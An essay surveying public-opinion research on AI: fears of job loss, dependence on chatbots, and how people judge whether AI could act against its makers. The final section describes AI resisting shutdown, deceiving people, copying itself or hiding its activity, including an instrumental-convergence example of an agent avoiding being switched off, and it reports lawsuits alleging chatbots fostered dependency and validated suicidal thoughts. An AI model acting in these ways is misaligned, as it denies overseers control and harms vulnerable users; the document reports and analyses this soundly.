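People bring up job loss without prompting when they talk about AI. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) recorded 1,087 US adults talking about AI in their own words that spring, and job loss was among their most common worries. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested campaign themes and found that job loss was among the strongest.

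Most workers don't fear for their own jobs, so that fear probably isn't the main reason people expect mass unemployment. In the UK, 38% of workers were worried about AI replacing them and 55% were not. The Philadelphia Fed (2026), a regional arm of the US central bank, surveyed 2,632 employed Americans around the turn of the year. They were very likely to deny that AI was affecting their own jobs or career opportunities, and very likely to agree that it was affecting the job market as a whole. People with no job to lose also expect job losses. Among Americans aged 65 and over, 63% foresaw fewer jobs. Judging by the UK figures, people who were out of work or retired were slightly more likely than workers to expect widespread unemployment.

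Personal stake helps explain who worries most about their own jobs. In the UK, 45% of graduate workers feared that AI would replace them, compared with 34% of other workers. Graduates were also more likely to think AI could already do at least some of their daily work as well as they could (49% against 33%). Gallup (2026), the American polling company, found that using AI raised workers' anxiety about losing their jobs, except where management was well organised. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. But in most of Gallup's surveys since 2023, only 3% to 4% thought their job was very likely to disappear within five years.

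Memories of earlier automation probably make the story easier to believe, since most adults have used a self-service checkout or seen film of robots building cars. But many people expect AI to threaten other kinds of work too. When King's College London asked which workers were most at risk, 38% of the public chose junior professionals and 22% chose people in routine manual jobs, such as factory workers and delivery drivers. Nearly half (46%) thought AI would replace computer programmers or reduce their number.

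Some people have seen someone lose a job to AI, or think they have. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) mentions an August survey in which more than a quarter of young American adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. This is only a rough measure of job losses, because dozens of people may know the same laid-off colleague. In the UK, 22% of employers using AI said they had cut roles or reduced hiring because of it.

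Layoffs are unusually rare in the United States. *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) reports that in October claims for unemployment benefits had been below 200,000 for a month, which has seldom happened since the 1960s. But companies are hiring very few people. Americans put their chance of finding a new job within three months of a layoff at 46%, and the share who were very concerned that people who want work can't find it rose from 27% in July 2022 to 48% in autumn 2026. In the UK, *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* (Work Foundation, 2026) cites official figures showing that 54% of adults were worried about employment in June, up 13 percentage points from a year before. A weak job market may make stories about AI more believable, or fear of AI may be making people gloomier about the job market.

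Most of the British public do not yet see AI as the main cause of the fall in entry-level job vacancies. King's College London told respondents that the number advertised had fallen by about a third since 2022 and asked what had contributed most. Only 10% chose AI, half as many as chose rising employment costs, although another 31% chose a combination of causes that included AI. Among students, 19% chose AI alone.

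Predictions by AI executives may also contribute to the public's fear, as Bobby Duffy, one of the researchers at King's College London, suggested. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and 56% of the UK public considered this likely. The survey can't confirm Duffy's suggestion, because respondents were given the prediction without Amodei's name and were not asked whether they had heard it before.

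The 56% also probably includes many people who agreed that things were heading in that direction but had no firm view about the number. When people had to estimate for themselves what proportion of entry-level roles AI would replace in the next three years, only 15% of the public chose a figure above half, though that question covered a shorter period and more kinds of job.

Fewer people believe hopeful forecasts. The World Economic Forum predicts that by 2030 AI will displace about 90 million jobs worldwide and create nearly twice as many. Only 25% of the UK public found this likely, compared with 47% of employers. Amodei has since become more optimistic about how jobs will adapt, but these answers suggest that the public may be harder to convince.

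### Why fewer people expect unrest

A chain of events can seem unlikely even to someone who thinks each step is likely. Suppose a person puts the chance of widespread job losses at 80%, the chance that these would lead to a lasting fall in incomes at 70%, and the chance that this would cause unrest at 60%. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34%. This person would reasonably pick "widespread unemployment" on one question and "not fast enough to cause civil unrest" on another. Belief can therefore fall from 57% to 22% between the two questions without anyone changing their mind about AI and jobs.

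The answer options probably widened the drop. The unemployment question offered two views, so anyone who expected large net losses had one obvious choice. The unrest question offered three, and the middle one let people expect job losses without predicting unrest. "Don't know" answers from the public also rose from 11% on worry to 26% on unemployment and 31% on unrest, so part of the drop comes from people who were undecided.

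Many people also seem to imagine a future in which the economy does well but workers do not. Berkowitz reports the first results of a monthly index by the news site Axios and the polling company CivicScience, based on answers from more than 7,300 American adults in October 2026. Positive answers led negative ones by 10 points on whether AI would speed up economic growth, but negative answers led by about 30 points on whether it would create more jobs. Job losses during a boom could still be a disaster for the people affected, though they would not be a recession.

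On this view, the main problem is who gets the money. In the UK, 65% of the public and 58% of employers thought the economic benefits of AI would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. Only 7% of the public thought society would share them fairly. In *UK Compass*, a study of British opinion based on focus groups and a survey, a former teacher in Lancashire said of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us."

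Americans are more divided over whether AI will worsen inequality than over whether it will eliminate jobs. In the October 2026 poll by ABC News and its partners, 65% saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, including majorities of every party, age and income group. Fewer, 54%, saw a high risk of greater economic inequality, including 66% of Democrats but only 36% of Republicans. Views on inequality varied little by income, which suggests that political outlook matters more here than how much people have to lose.

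### Pay, purpose and retraining

Losing a job to a machine can hurt people in ways that replacing their income would not fix. Among the British public, 42% said AI would make young people worse off than their parents' generation in having fulfilling and meaningful work, compared with 34% who said the same about financial security.

Focus groups and open-ended answers help explain why. The Independent Center, an American group interested in voters outside the two main parties, quotes a man named Thomas in *Independent Voters Are Telling Us the Truth About AI*. He hoped AI would leave some work for people because he did not want to end up "sitting at home with nothing to do". The Center treats his remark as a matter of economic security, but Thomas was talking about idleness and did not mention money.

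Other people think they could find purpose without a job if they had an income. In Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce*, some respondents proposed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. One wanted it so people could "pursue what fulfills them". Democrats gave answers of this kind about seven times as often as Republicans.

Skilled workers may fear that their expertise will no longer be valued. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) argues that AI can erode workers' dignity and professional identity even when it raises productivity. It cites research on radiographers anxious about losing skills and teachers no longer sure of their role. Some employers' views give workers reason to feel replaceable. King's College London asked employers how they would approach cutting staff if AI meant they needed fewer people.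 Half would see it as a straightforward business decision (30%) or a positive step for efficiency (20%), while 17% would find it very difficult and try to avoid redundancies.

When asked to choose, 27% of the UK public and 43% of employers said individuals should be mainly responsible for keeping their skills up to date, while 53% of the public wanted the government to guarantee retraining and support for workers whose jobs AI displaces. The same share of the public supported funding retraining through a tax on companies that replace workers with AI. The choice was somewhat artificial, since someone could feel responsible for keeping their skills current and still want help after losing a job.

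Workers are doing little to prepare. Only 25% had taken a course on using AI tools, and 21% had looked for work they thought AI was less likely to affect. Just over half thought it unlikely that AI would ever force them to retrain for another career, though 44% of workers under 30 thought it likely. In addition, 42% of workers said their employer had given them no clear guidance on whether to use AI.

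### Financial crashes and infrastructure failures

AI could cause a collapse in ways other than unemployment. Investors could lose so much money on AI companies that banks fail, or a fault in an AI system could cut off electricity or payments. King's College London did not ask about either story, and the nearest American figures come from different questions. In the ABC News poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Such a hack could black out a city, but respondents rated only the risk of the hack itself. Brown and Rothschild report that half of Americans were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, but that concern could be about a stock market crash, lost jobs or something else.

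In October 2026, Americans gave an average 45.3% chance that unemployment would be higher a year later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Households Put 45.3% Odds on Rising Unemployment, Highest Since April 2020* (2026). This figure covers every possible cause of unemployment, so it doesn't measure how many people expect AI to cause a crash.

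## Why people see dependency on AI in others more than in themselves

Workers tend to expect AI to eliminate other people's jobs but not their own. Americans' answers about dependency show a similar gap. Many say AI will make people less creative and less close to each other, but far fewer chatbot users say it has done either to them.

Dependency can mean at least three things. People may let AI do so much of their writing and reasoning that they lose the ability to do it themselves. They may turn to chatbots in place of friends, partners or counsellors. Or they may hand important decisions to machines, such as who gets a loan or which treatment a patient needs.

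### Skills, relationships and decisions

The fear of losing skills is widespread. In September 2025, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues of Pew Research Center reported that 53% of US adults thought AI would worsen people's ability to think creatively, while 16% thought it would improve it. In a survey by Anthropic, 56% of Americans feared cognitive dependency, compared with 64% who feared job loss and 52% who feared misinformation. Misinformation ranked first among the sixteen concerns in the Clearer Thinking study, but lost skills were not on the list, so the ranking can't show how dependency as a whole compares with misuse.

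Half of adults in the same Pew survey said AI would hurt people's ability to form meaningful relationships, according to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025). When the polling company SSRS asked 977 adults about relationships that October, 56% of all adults and 61% of those under 30 expected AI to do harm, according to the research firm Edison Research's weekly newsletter (2025). *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 69% of 1,505 US adults surveyed for Elon University in May 2026 said AI would weaken bonds between people.

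Americans mostly want a person to have the final say on decisions. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, report that 60% of adults were uncomfortable with the use of AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Respondents were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding insurance claims.

Yet many people consult AI about important decisions of their own. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 43% of chatbot users had used one for major decisions, and 49% said chatbots had played a role in managing a medical condition. It still makes sense for them to worry about other people's dependence on AI, because when institutions hand decisions to machines, the person harmed is often not the person who became dependent. A patient can ignore a chatbot's answer about a diagnosis, but can't ignore the decisions of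 an insurer that relies on one.

### What users report about themselves

Pew Research Center has since asked people about their own experience. *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults, 49% of whom used chatbots. The table shows Pew's results on creativity and relationships, recalculated as shares of those users. The figures on critical thinking come from Rainie and Anderson.

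| Ability | Judgements about people in general | Users' judgements about themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 53% thought AI would worsen it, 16% improve it | About 22% said chatbots hurt it, 43% said they helped |
| Critical thinking | 55% were not confident people would keep it, 15% were confident | 8% said AI had worsened it, 42% improved it |
| Relationships | 50% thought AI would worsen them | About 14% said chatbots hurt them, 12% said they helped |

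The two columns don't measure exactly the same thing, because the judgements about people in general concern the future, while users were describing their lives so far. Someone could think AI has not harmed them yet but will eventually harm everybody, including them. People who had bad experiences with chatbots may also have stopped using them, which would make the remaining users look more satisfied.

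Users admit to more when asked about a habit than when asked about a lost ability. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 39% said they were growing overly dependent on chatbots for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 51% felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking easy shortcuts. Only 8% said AI had worsened their critical thinking, so at least 31% reported growing dependence without reporting that decline. They may think the habit does no damage, or that they could drop it. A question about habits may also feel less insulting than one about ability, which could partly explain why the claim that AI makes people dumber failed in focus groups.

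The Clearer Thinking study measured the gap for AI as a whole. Travis M. reports that at the start of the study, 55% of participants expressed high concern about AI's effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives. 43% of participants were more concerned about society than about themselves, 54% were equally concerned about both, and 2.4% were more concerned about themselves.

People who see more dependency in others than in themselves may not be mistaken. Suppose that 20 out of 100 chatbot users will lose the ability to write a decent letter, and that everyone correctly foresees who they are. All 100 could say that AI harms people's writing, and 80 of them could say that it won't harm their own. The Clearer Thinking question also covered every effect of AI, so a retired teacher's greater worry about society might come from job losses or deepfakes rather than dependency.

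### The third-person effect

Researchers can detect errors more easily when they ask people to compare themselves with others. In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison proposed that people expect a persuasive message to influence others more than themselves. He called this the third-person effect, because the expected influence is on "them" and not on "me" or "you". In one of his examples, from the Second World War, Japanese forces dropped leaflets on a unit of Black American soldiers on Iwo Jima, urging them not to risk their lives for white people. Commanders withdrew the unit the next day, although there was no evidence that the leaflets had swayed the soldiers.

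Researchers have since applied the idea to many kinds of media, and *Cognitive load, emotional asymmetry and the third-person effect* (2026) applies it to AI-generated health misinformation. People may make the same comparison between themselves and others when they think about dependency on chatbots, although depending on a chatbot is different from being persuaded by a leaflet.

*I see a double-edged sword* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a national survey of 1,004 Americans about ChatGPT. Respondents tended to believe that they would benefit from it more than other people would, and that they were better at using it critically, ethically and efficiently. If the sample resembles the country, its members can't on average be more capable than other Americans. The gap in perceived ability was related to how much respondents thought they knew about ChatGPT but not to how much they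 actually knew.

Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, studied tools that rewrite people's messages or alter their voice or their appearance on video. In their first study, 477 British participants rated how likely they and other people were to use such tools, and rated others as more likely. Answering both questions may have encouraged them to contrast the two. The second study avoided this by asking each of 765 Americans only about themselves or only about others, and the gap remained. On a scale from 0 to 100, those asked about themselves rated their likelihood of using the tools at 40 on average, while those asked about others gave an average rating of 71.

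The Americans also expected others to have fewer scruples. For their own use, each extra point of acceptability went with 0.78 points more expected use. For other people's use the figure was only 0.34, so participants expected others to be less influenced by whether using the tools was acceptable. They rated others' use as slightly more acceptable than their own, so general disapproval of other people does not explain the difference.

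Neither study asked about lost skills or loneliness, so they only indirectly support a third-person effect for dependency. The effect may also apply mainly to strangers. Participants in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) thought their friends, relatives and close colleagues were much less likely than the general US population to write messages with AI. They also underestimated how many Americans did so, which suggests that people don't always overestimate how much others use AI.

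Part of the gap may come from people misjudging themselves. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes a study led by Aalto University in which people who used ChatGPT overestimated their own performance. Those who considered themselves more AI-literate tended to overestimate their abilities more. If confident users are poor judges of their own performance, their reports of improved critical thinking are weak evidence that it has improved.

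### Why children are the exception

People seem to see less risk of dependency in themselves and those close to them than in others, but parents worry about their own children. One likely reason is that adults trust their own judgement but not a 14-year-old's. Harm to a child also harms the parent. Adults may also accept limits on children's use of AI that they would resent for themselves. In Anthropic's survey, 52% of Americans wanted government action on child safety, second only to privacy at 56%.

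Parents have particular reasons to worry about AI friends and romantic partners. A companion chatbot is available all night and seldom disagrees, the company that owns it may profit from keeping the child talking, and parents usually can't see the conversation. They may fear that their child will stop confiding in people or will learn to expect a partner who never has needs.

Surveys of adults suggest that such attachments are fairly common.

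- Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* reports a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30. Of those who were dating, engaged or married, 15% regularly talked to a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner.
- In Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 27% of US adults used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, and a third of this group considered their AI a friend.
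- Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI for mental health feel little attachment* found more distance. Among 353 adults who had used AI for mental health or emotional support, 56% felt little or no attachment to it and 16% felt very or extremely attached.

These figures cover what adults do and feel, and don't measure how many parents are worried. The Verasight result may also do little to reassure a parent, because a teenager might become attached more easily than an adult or be less willing to admit it.

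Two lawsuits drew wide attention to worries about dependency on AI. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, in Florida. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot that played a romantic partner. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had also died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had become his closest confidant and had validated his suicidal thoughts. Suicide rarely has a single cause.

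Trippenbach and colleagues report that online searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when news stories about AI and suicide became prominent. In their message tests, children were one of the two strongest campaign themes. They offer two explanations for the public's response. People judge an event more common when they can easily recall an example, and they engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives. A parent can imagine the loss of a child far more easily than a takeover by superintelligent machines.

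Searches measure attention, so they can't show whether parents became more convinced that chatbots endanger their own children. Despite the publicity, relationships with AIs still ranked fifteenth out of sixteen worries in the Clearer Thinking study, which took place about two months after the Raine lawsuit. But that item was about companionship in general. Travis M. notes that children's access to inappropriate content was becoming a more prominent concern at the time and was not on the list.

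Children may be less of an exception than they seem. Some parents may think mainly of other people's children, whose parents they imagine to be less watchful, which would be another example of the third-person effect. A survey could test this by asking parents about their own child and about other children of the same age.

### Regular users and non-users

Using AI every day doesn't seem to make people much less likely to believe that it damages relationships. SSRS conducted its October 2025 survey with the Project Liberty Institute, a research organisation concerned with technology and society. In Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren’t Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* (2025), 37% of adults used AI daily. Of these daily users, 53% thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships and 12% thought it would make them better. Since 56% of all adults expected harm,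 the share among everyone else must have been about

(56 − 0.37 × 53) ÷ 0.63 = 58%

A difference of five points is within sampling error for groups of this size.

Among daily users, 46% said AI would make people better at solving problems and 39% said it would make them better at making decisions, while the public as a whole leaned negative on both. People who used AI almost constantly were the most hopeful, but they made up only 4% of adults, or about 40 people in the sample. A single survey can't show that using AI changed anyone's mind, because people who expect it to weaken their thinking may avoid it.

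Groups with high chatbot use can differ in how they expect AI to affect them. In Pew's February results, 66% of adults under 30 and 70% of Asian adults used chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). When asked how AI would affect them personally over the next 20 years, the young adults leaned negative (37% negative, 20% positive), while the Asian adults leaned positive (41% positive, 20% negative).

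Among users, enjoying a benefit of AI and fearing dependence on it often go together. Anthropic used an automated interviewer to talk to users of its chatbot Claude in 159 countries for *What 81,000 people want from AI*. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely to fear becoming dependent on it. This could mean experience makes this form of dependency more believable. But people who bring up emotional support also have more occasion to mention its risks, and the study included no non-users for comparison.

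Some heavy users do recognise signs of dependency in themselves. In interviews described in PsyPost's *How relying on ChatGPT affects human memory and critical thinking*, some users reported shorter attention spans, and others had begun to doubt their judgement and ask ChatGPT to approve simple decisions. One student said, "I feel like my memory has become weaker". The interviews can't show how common such changes are or whether ChatGPT caused them.

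### Echoes of television and social media

A sceptic could argue that many poll respondents find stories of dependency on AI credible because they have heard similar ones before. Critics said television made children passive and social media made teenagers lonely, and respondents may simply be repeating these complaints about AI. Some people do reason from one technology to another. In YouGov's UK interviews in April 2026, a woman in London said social media had already manipulated people and AI could do so "on steroids". A woman in Wales said "AI makes us passive", which is close to the old complaint about television.

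People who are relaxed about AI also compare it to older technologies. A man in the North East of England told YouGov's interviewer, "I think of AI as a calculator", and said the value of his work was in the end product. If such comparisons were a reason to dismiss other people's fear of AI, they would be an equally good reason to dismiss his lack of worry.

The fear of depending on AI could be correct even though it resembles older fears, which may themselves have been partly right. AI can also do things television could not, such as write an essay or answer a lonely person by name. Some direct evidence supports part of the claim that AI weakens people's skills. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which access to AI advice cut accuracy from 27% to 9% and raised confidence from 30% to 76%, because people trusted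 wrong answers. In a study described in MIT's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, a fifth of participants gradually moved from relying on themselves to passively accepting a chatbot's guidance.

Both studies show people trusting AI too readily while using it, but they don't show that people permanently lose skills. To test for lasting loss, researchers would have to measure people's unaided abilities over several years and compare heavy users with similar people who rarely use AI.

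## How people reason about whether an AI could act against its makers

Someone can worry about depending on chatbots while assuming that chatbots only do what companies build them to do. To find a misalignment story credible, people must accept that a system could do something its makers didn't intend, and that the makers might fail to stop it. Most polls don't ask why people accept or reject this, but researchers have recorded some of their reasoning through open-ended questions and interviews.

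### Why some Americans rejected the extinction statement in 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked 1,101 Americans on Prolific whether they agreed with the statement and why. It then sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed into themes, with some answers fitting more than one.

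| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown" |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon" |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% | "AI will always rely on humans" |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | "I think AI technology should be embraced" |
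| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness" |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |

The most common reason for disagreeing with the statement was that it put AI next to nuclear war and pandemics. This objection has little to do with misalignment, and people could raise it while still thinking AI dangerous. More recent polling also shows that people can believe the extinction story without giving it priority. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters around the start of June 2026 and found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, left AI out of their top two.

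Of the people who rejected the idea of extinction from AI, only about 30 said that AI would stay under control, and about 17 said that it was not capable of causing such harm. Together they made up at most 14% of this group. More people may have held these views, since many gave no reason. Rethink Priorities also cautions that people may not know why they hold a view, and that some would keep objecting even if someone answered their stated objection.

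The people who said "not yet" often argued that existing AI was too limited to be a priority. One mentioned that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not reliably take dictation. This reasoning only works if AI will improve slowly, or if people will have time to react when it improves. It is also dated, because AI systems increasingly operate by themselves as agents, as Kestin and Soares (2026) note in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The 2023 percentages are therefore a poor guide to what objectors would write today.

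### More recent answers

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, published by Pew Research Center in September 2025, found that 57% of US adults rated AI's risks to society as high. Asked to give their main reason in their own words, these adults most often cited the erosion of human abilities and connections (27%), followed by damage to accurate information (18%), doubts about people's ability to control AI (17%) and criminal or other malicious uses (11%).

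Answers about control came ahead of answers about crime, but this may not contradict the polls in which misuse worries people more than AI acting alone. Pew's example of an answer about control came from a man in his sixties who thought society would be "too slow to regulate and control AI". He was describing slow governments, and his worry doesn't depend on an AI having a goal of its own. Some of the answers about information probably also concerned deliberate fakery, which is misuse.

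In April 2026, YouGov used an automated interviewer to ask 1,184 Americans what they would tell the leaders of AI companies, and 20% brought up long-term existential risk. YouGov's category for this risk included both people using AI as a weapon and AI escaping human control. The participants had also chosen to chat with an AI about AI, so the 20% figure is not representative of Americans as a whole.

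Some people judge the risk by whether the makers seem to be in control. In spoken answers collected for Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), a few people remarked without prompting that even those who build AI don't seem to feel in control of it. Others judge by how a chatbot treats them. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) quotes a user who thought that if a system's instinct was to "catalog my weaknesses", more powerful systems might "use people instead of helping them". People reason the same way about colleagues, expecting someone who is petty with a little power to be worse with more. This reasoning is less reliable for chatbots, because their apparent character can change with the wording of a request.

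### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

Much of this reasoning starts from one of two pictures of AI, as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs clustered around these two pictures. The experts were mostly academics, and only about a tenth of those invited took part, so the survey can't show how common either picture is. The table applies both pictures to questions that members of the public raise.

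| Question | AI as a tool | AI as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Can people switch it off? | Yes, like any other machine | Perhaps not, if it can foresee the attempt |
| Does it have motives? | No, only its makers and users do | It has goals, which may differ from the ones its makers wanted |
| Who is to blame for harm? | Whoever misused it or built it badly | Whoever released a system they could not control, and perhaps the AI itself |

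One of the objectors in 2023 could not see why a computer running a dangerous AI "cannot just be shut off". This is a good objection if the program runs on a single machine with someone watching it, but a weaker one if the program can copy itself to other machines or hide what it is doing, or if a hospital can't run without it. Experts disagree too. In Field's survey, 35% agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29.

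AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely US voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. This doesn't show whether they think of AI as a tool or as an agent. People might want an off switch for a tool, for the same reason that a table saw has an emergency stop, or for an agent, though they might then doubt that it would work.

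Several objectors argued that AI has no emotions and therefore no reason to take over, but the main argument for the agent picture doesn't depend on emotions. Suppose a promoter tells an AI agent to sell as many concert tickets as possible by Friday. If someone switches the agent off on Wednesday, it will sell fewer tickets, so a system that plans well enough could find that avoiding shutdown helps it do its job. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, because systems with very different goals would tend to take the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on. Among Field's experts, 63% had never heard of the term or had heard only the name, so probably few members of the public know the argument.

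Another common objection was that AI does only what people program it to do. This is true of a pocket calculator, but developers train a chatbot on huge numbers of examples instead of writing its answers or most of its habits line by line, so it can learn behaviour that nobody chose. The fact that people made a system therefore doesn't prove that it will do what they want, though this is no evidence that it will turn against anyone.

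People who think of AI as a tool can still be very afraid of it. One objector thought that governments using AI on their own citizens were a much greater danger than any rogue AI. Someone who reasons this way finds misuse credible but sees misalignment as close to a category mistake, because they think a tool has no aims of its own.

Americans compare AI both to objects and to things that act, and some of their comparisons fit neither group. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" and analysed almost 12,000 answers from May 2023 to August 2024. The most common comparisons were with a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). By a rough count of their categories, about a third of the answers compared AI to an object or a store of information, such as a tool, computer or library, and about another third compared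 it to something that acts, such as an assistant, child, robot or genie.

Over those months people increasingly described AI in human-like terms (up 34%), but they usually imagined it as friendly. Comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common, and the descriptions grew warmer. To find misalignment credible, people must therefore both see AI as something like a person and doubt its loyalty. One participant did both, comparing AI to a "tame wolf" that was cool but could be dangerous.

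People can also reject the extinction story without thinking of AI as a mere tool. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, a popular American interview show. The AI researcher Yann LeCun accepted that some AI systems might try to manipulate people, but expected people's own AI assistants to block them, much as spam filters block junk email. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Neither thought extinction acceptable. They disagreed about how fast AI would advance and whether people could recover from failures. Koçak and colleagues found that guests' disagreements about existential risk generally came from differing forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Members of the public who say "not yet" or "we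 will control it" are making the same kinds of claim more briefly.

### Whether knowing more makes the story credible

Many people don't know about the behaviour that makes AI seem like an agent. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) tested 2,000 US adults on what AI could already do. The poll was published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Just under half of respondents knew that AI could deceive humans, and fewer knew that it could act to stop people from shutting it down. Among those who scored high on the whole test, 77% said the risk of AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 52% of those who scored low.

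Part of that gap comes from how the pollster defined knowledge. At least two of the 16 test items were about deception and resisting shutdown, so people who already thought of AI as an agent scored higher. Low scorers were also less likely to call the benefits of superhuman AI good reasons to develop it, but only by 17 points at most, so their answers don't just reflect a reluctance to agree with anything. Using AI is different from knowing about these abilities, and frequent users and self-described experts tended to answer like low scorers.

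People new to the argument that AI could become misaligned may find it persuasive. In March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after an event at Harvard University, where Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction and the moderator raised objections. Kestin and Soares found that 9 of the 15 attendees who had known little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk, and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so other newcomers might be harder to persuade.

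### Failures people can see

People may find misalignment hard to believe partly because its cause is hidden. A system could learn an unintended goal in training and still give good answers for months, until it met a situation in which that goal led to bad ones. Until then, a user reading its answers would see nothing wrong.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, a Carnegie Mellon University study by Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), measured which AI failures come to mind. It used 24 scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso, covering 12 failure modes, or recurring ways in which AI systems and the people around them go wrong. In August 2025, each of 960 US participants read one scenario. About half read only the situation, such as asking Waso for a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy, and said what might go wrong. The rest also read what went wrong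 (the recipe included a cereal containing nuts) and judged how likely this was in real life.

Of the answers from participants who had to think of a failure themselves, 27.8% mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% mentioned invented facts. Participants rarely mentioned people using a system maliciously, or companies collecting or using data improperly or releasing a system without making its limits clear. Li and colleagues conclude that users notice the failures they experience directly and often miss those that arise earlier, when companies design and release a system.

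If that is right, people should find misalignment stories harder to believe, because their causes also lie in development. The study did not test this, since none of its 12 failure modes involved an AI pursuing goals of its own. People may also believe in a danger they don't mention. Participants seldom raised malicious use, yet misuse stories topped the Clearer Thinking ranking. The Waso scenarios mostly cast participants as the user, and Li and colleagues note that this may have discouraged them from imagining users who do harm.

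The sample also matters, because 93% of participants used generative AI. The few non-users raised improper data collection more often, and one called the technology a product of theft and plagiarism. People can't tell from a chatbot's answers how a company gathered its data, so these participants must have learned about it some other way. News or conversation can evidently make a hidden cause credible to people with no direct experience of it.

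When asked who should address AI's harms, 48.9% of participants named governments or regulators, 46.7% named AI companies and 11.6% named users. These answers do not show whom participants would blame, because someone can want the government to deal with a problem it did not cause.

### An experiment on human-like language

Journalists and companies often write that an AI "thinks" or "decides". Critics worry that such language leads readers to mistake software for an agent. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They surveyed US participants on Prolific between January and May 2026 and analysed the answers of 815 who passed a reading test.

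Most participants read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or recommendation systems, which suggest what to watch or buy. The researchers wrote two versions of each set. One human-like passage said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", where the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the responsibility of the user, the developer and the AI itself in short stories about harm. They also rated statements about losing control, for instance that humans may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. The researchers calculated

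effect of human-like language = (average change after the human-like version) − (average change after the plain version)

The researchers judged each effect with a Bayes factor, which measures how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, it can give evidence that an effect is absent or very small. With both technologies combined, the data favoured little or no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including all three responsibility rankings and loss of control. For language models alone, the results on loss of control and the AI's own responsibility were inconclusive.

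Another 97 participants read what the researchers called the Doomsday packet, which warned of catastrophic harm from AI. Afterwards they took a much more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The shift on testing is less certain, because participants answered different questions before and after reading and the analysis did not compare them with another group.

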